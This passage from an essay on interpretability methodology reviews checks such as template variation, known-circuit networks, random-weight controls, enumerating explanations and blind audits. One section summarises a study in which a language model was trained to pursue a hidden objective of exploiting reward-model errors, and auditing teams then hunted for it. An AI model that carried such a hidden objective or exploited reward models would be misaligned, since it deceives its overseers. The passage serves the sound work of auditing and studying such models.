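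Wimsatt warns that heuristics used together make shared mistakes harder to find, because each helps to hide the others' biases. For instance, Wang and colleagues replaced the components outside their circuit with averages computed separately for each template, which preserved the template's grammar. Suppose another researcher tests such a circuit on ten new templates and computes new averages for each. The components outside the circuit still supply the grammar, so the circuit may score well on all ten, and the researcher may decide that it is both general and complete. Varying the templates was a good check on item 9, but the averages hid how much the circuit relied on the components outside it. To find out, the researcher would have to change the averaging method along with the templates, by taking averages across templates.

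### One level up and one level down

In multi-level analysis, a researcher models a process at the level of interest and at the levels above and below it, then asks whether the assumptions made at each level make sense at the others. Wimsatt calls this working back and forth between levels. It prevents a lower-level model from simplifying away what someone at a higher level wants to explain.

The group-selection models also assumed that groups differ in how long they last but not in how many new groups they produce. The equivalent assumption one level down is that animals differ in lifespan but all reproduce at the same rate. No biologist would accept that, because, as Wimsatt points out, differences in reproductive rate affect selection far more than differences in longevity. The group models left out the more important difference, but the omission seems harmless to someone thinking about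 organisms and genes.

The procedure needs a lower limit as well as a wide enough outer boundary. Wimsatt suggests stating the lowest level at which specific parts matter to the explanation. To explain how a gene's position affects its activity, a biologist must consider the groups of genes that switch on and off together, but not the physics of the chemical bonds.

In a language model, an average activation looks like a neutral replacement at the level of attention heads. One level down, in terms of features, it may be a value the model never produces, such as the midpoint between singular and plural. One level up, in terms of behaviour, a researcher can check whether the ablated model still writes normal English. Multi-level analysis works best against simplified environments (item 6) and the habit of explaining everything at one level (item 4). It depends on a decent description at each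 level, and researchers still disagree about the features of language models.

### Varying laboratory conditions on purpose

In the study in Portland, Edmonton and Albany, standardised mouse experiments gave different results in different laboratories. Some animal researchers concluded that standardisation was part of the problem and began to vary the conditions deliberately within each experiment. They reasoned that a difference between strains that holds across several ages and kinds of cage is more likely to hold in another laboratory.

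Richter and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, tested whether deliberately varying conditions makes results more reproducible across laboratories. Six laboratories each ordered 64 female mice of two inbred strains and compared the strains on five common behavioural tests. Each laboratory used two designs, one that kept conditions as uniform as possible and one that systematically varied the age at which the mice were tested and the objects in their cages. Varying the conditions tended to make the results more reproducible, but the effect was too weak to account for the large differences between laboratories. Other factors apparently differed more between the laboratories than age and cage objects did.

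Using several laboratories varies conditions more drastically. Voelkl and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of Preclinical Animal Research Improves with Heterogeneity of Study Samples*, simulated this with data from 440 studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. They measured how often a study's margin of error included the true size of the effect. Spreading the same number of animals over two to four laboratories raised this by up to 42 percentage points. Larger samples in a single laboratory made the margin less likely to include the true effect, because they narrowed it around a value specific to that laboratory.

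Deliberately varying an animal's environment shows which results depend on keeping it constant (item 9) and makes it harder to attribute to the animal what depends on its surroundings (item 1). It does not reveal the effects of factors that nobody thinks to vary, or correct mistaken inferences from a knockout (item 14). Testing a language model's circuit across prompt templates has the same benefits and limits.

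### Networks with a known circuit

Unlike geneticists, interpretability researchers can build a system whose workings they already know and then test whether a method recovers them. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) translates short human-written programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that most language models are. To get more realistic examples, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *InterpBench* to follow chosen circuits, including one for identifying indirect objects, while preventing components outside the circuit from affecting the output.

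A method can then be scored against the true circuit. Suppose the true circuit has 10 connections and a method returns 12, of which 9 are correct. Unlike a faithfulness score, this comparison shows that the method found 90% of the circuit and that 75% of the connections it returned are correct.

In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where the true features were known, autoencoders that recovered only 9% of those features still accounted for 71% of the variance. For a real language model, whose true features are unknown, a researcher could calculate only the variance figure.

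Testing methods on networks built to have known answers helps catch three errors in interpreting experiments: reading a function from a deficit (item 14), giving each part one function (item 15) and overlooking damage (item 16). It does little about items 10 and 12, because a network built for the purpose is about as unrepresentative as an inbred rat. It can also hide wrong categories (item 18). If a network is built around steps that a person would use, a method that looks only for such steps will do well on it but could do badly on a model that works differently.

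### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control is to run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia models of various sizes with autoencoders trained on versions of the same models with random weights. An automated procedure wrote a description of each feature and scored how well the description predicted the feature's activity. The scores were similar for trained and random networks.

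A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so regularities in the text survive and an autoencoder can find them. A researcher who looked only at the trained model might have credited it with structure that came from the text. This is item 1 in almost its original form, and comparison with a random network is the best remedy for it on this list. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but this kind of score cannot establish that they are.

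Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network, and compared the result with fully trained autoencoders. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when used to detect properties of the text, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour. Training every part of the autoencoder made little difference on any of these tests, which should concern anyone who relies on the tool (item 20).

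Random controls miss errors that arise only in networks that can perform a task. A circuit that works on just one template (item 9) or whose parts have the wrong labels (item 15) will still easily beat a random network. Drori's nonsense task is a better control for circuits because it keeps the trained network and makes the task meaningless.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even when a method passes these checks, a different explanation might fit just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One of them computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could describe this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two descriptions use different intermediate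 steps but always give the same answers.

In one such network, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, they found about 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations, or more than 45,000 in total. They also found several answers when they worked in the other direction, from a proposed algorithm to the place in the network that carries it out.

Some of these explanations may differ only in wording, and Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters a great deal for a claim that a model works in one way and not another. Enumerating alternatives undermines the assumption that each function has one part (item 15) and can show that the researcher's categories are one choice among many (item 18). It does not protect against a limited set of inputs (item 9). XOR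 has only four possible inputs, so all of them were covered, but two explanations that agree on every prompt in a dataset may still disagree on a prompt outside it.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Unlike in all the previous checks, researchers in a blind audit don't know what the right answer should look like. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained or what was wrong with it.

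Three of the four teams found the hidden objective by using sparse autoencoders, trying to provoke the behaviour, and searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it. Minder and colleagues similarly found that an agent restricted to chatting did much worse, though one team's failure is weak evidence by itself.

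Blind audits are the best defence against tool-binding (item 20) and the assumption that one perspective is enough (item 19), because a team gets no credit for interesting features that don't lead to the flaw. They also stop researchers from choosing prompts that suit an expected answer. They don't remove item 12, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. A team can also find the flaw without learning which parts of the model produce it, so the audit provides little evidence about items 14 and 15. Including some models with no planted flaw would show how often teams raise false alarms.

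### What the checks cost

One or two people can run several of these checks. GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary computer, so they can test a circuit on new templates, change the replacement values or unfreeze attention. The networks with known circuits are small too. A random-network control for an autoencoder requires training a second autoencoder in the same way, which takes little compute for a small model. For a transcoder with 30 million features, it would roughly double an already large amount of compute.

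Listing every explanation soon becomes impossible, since the attention heads in GPT-2 small alone can form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. A small team can instead restart its search many times, as Drori did from 100 starting points, and check whether equally good circuits disagree on new prompts. This can show that an explanation is not unique, but it cannot prove uniqueness.

No team can fully check everything it relies on. Wimsatt cites the psychologist Donald Campbell's estimate that scientists doubt about 5% of what they use at any one time and trust the rest. A team with little money does best to check the assumption that all its methods share, which in circuit analysis is usually the choice of prompts.

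Blind audits need the most people, because those who plant the flaw can't also look for it. A small group could run one on a small model, with one colleague planting a flaw and another looking for it without being told what it is. Measuring how well a method works takes many more audits. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. Estimating a rate of 75% to within 10 percentage points would take about 70 audits, each by a team that had not seen the answer.
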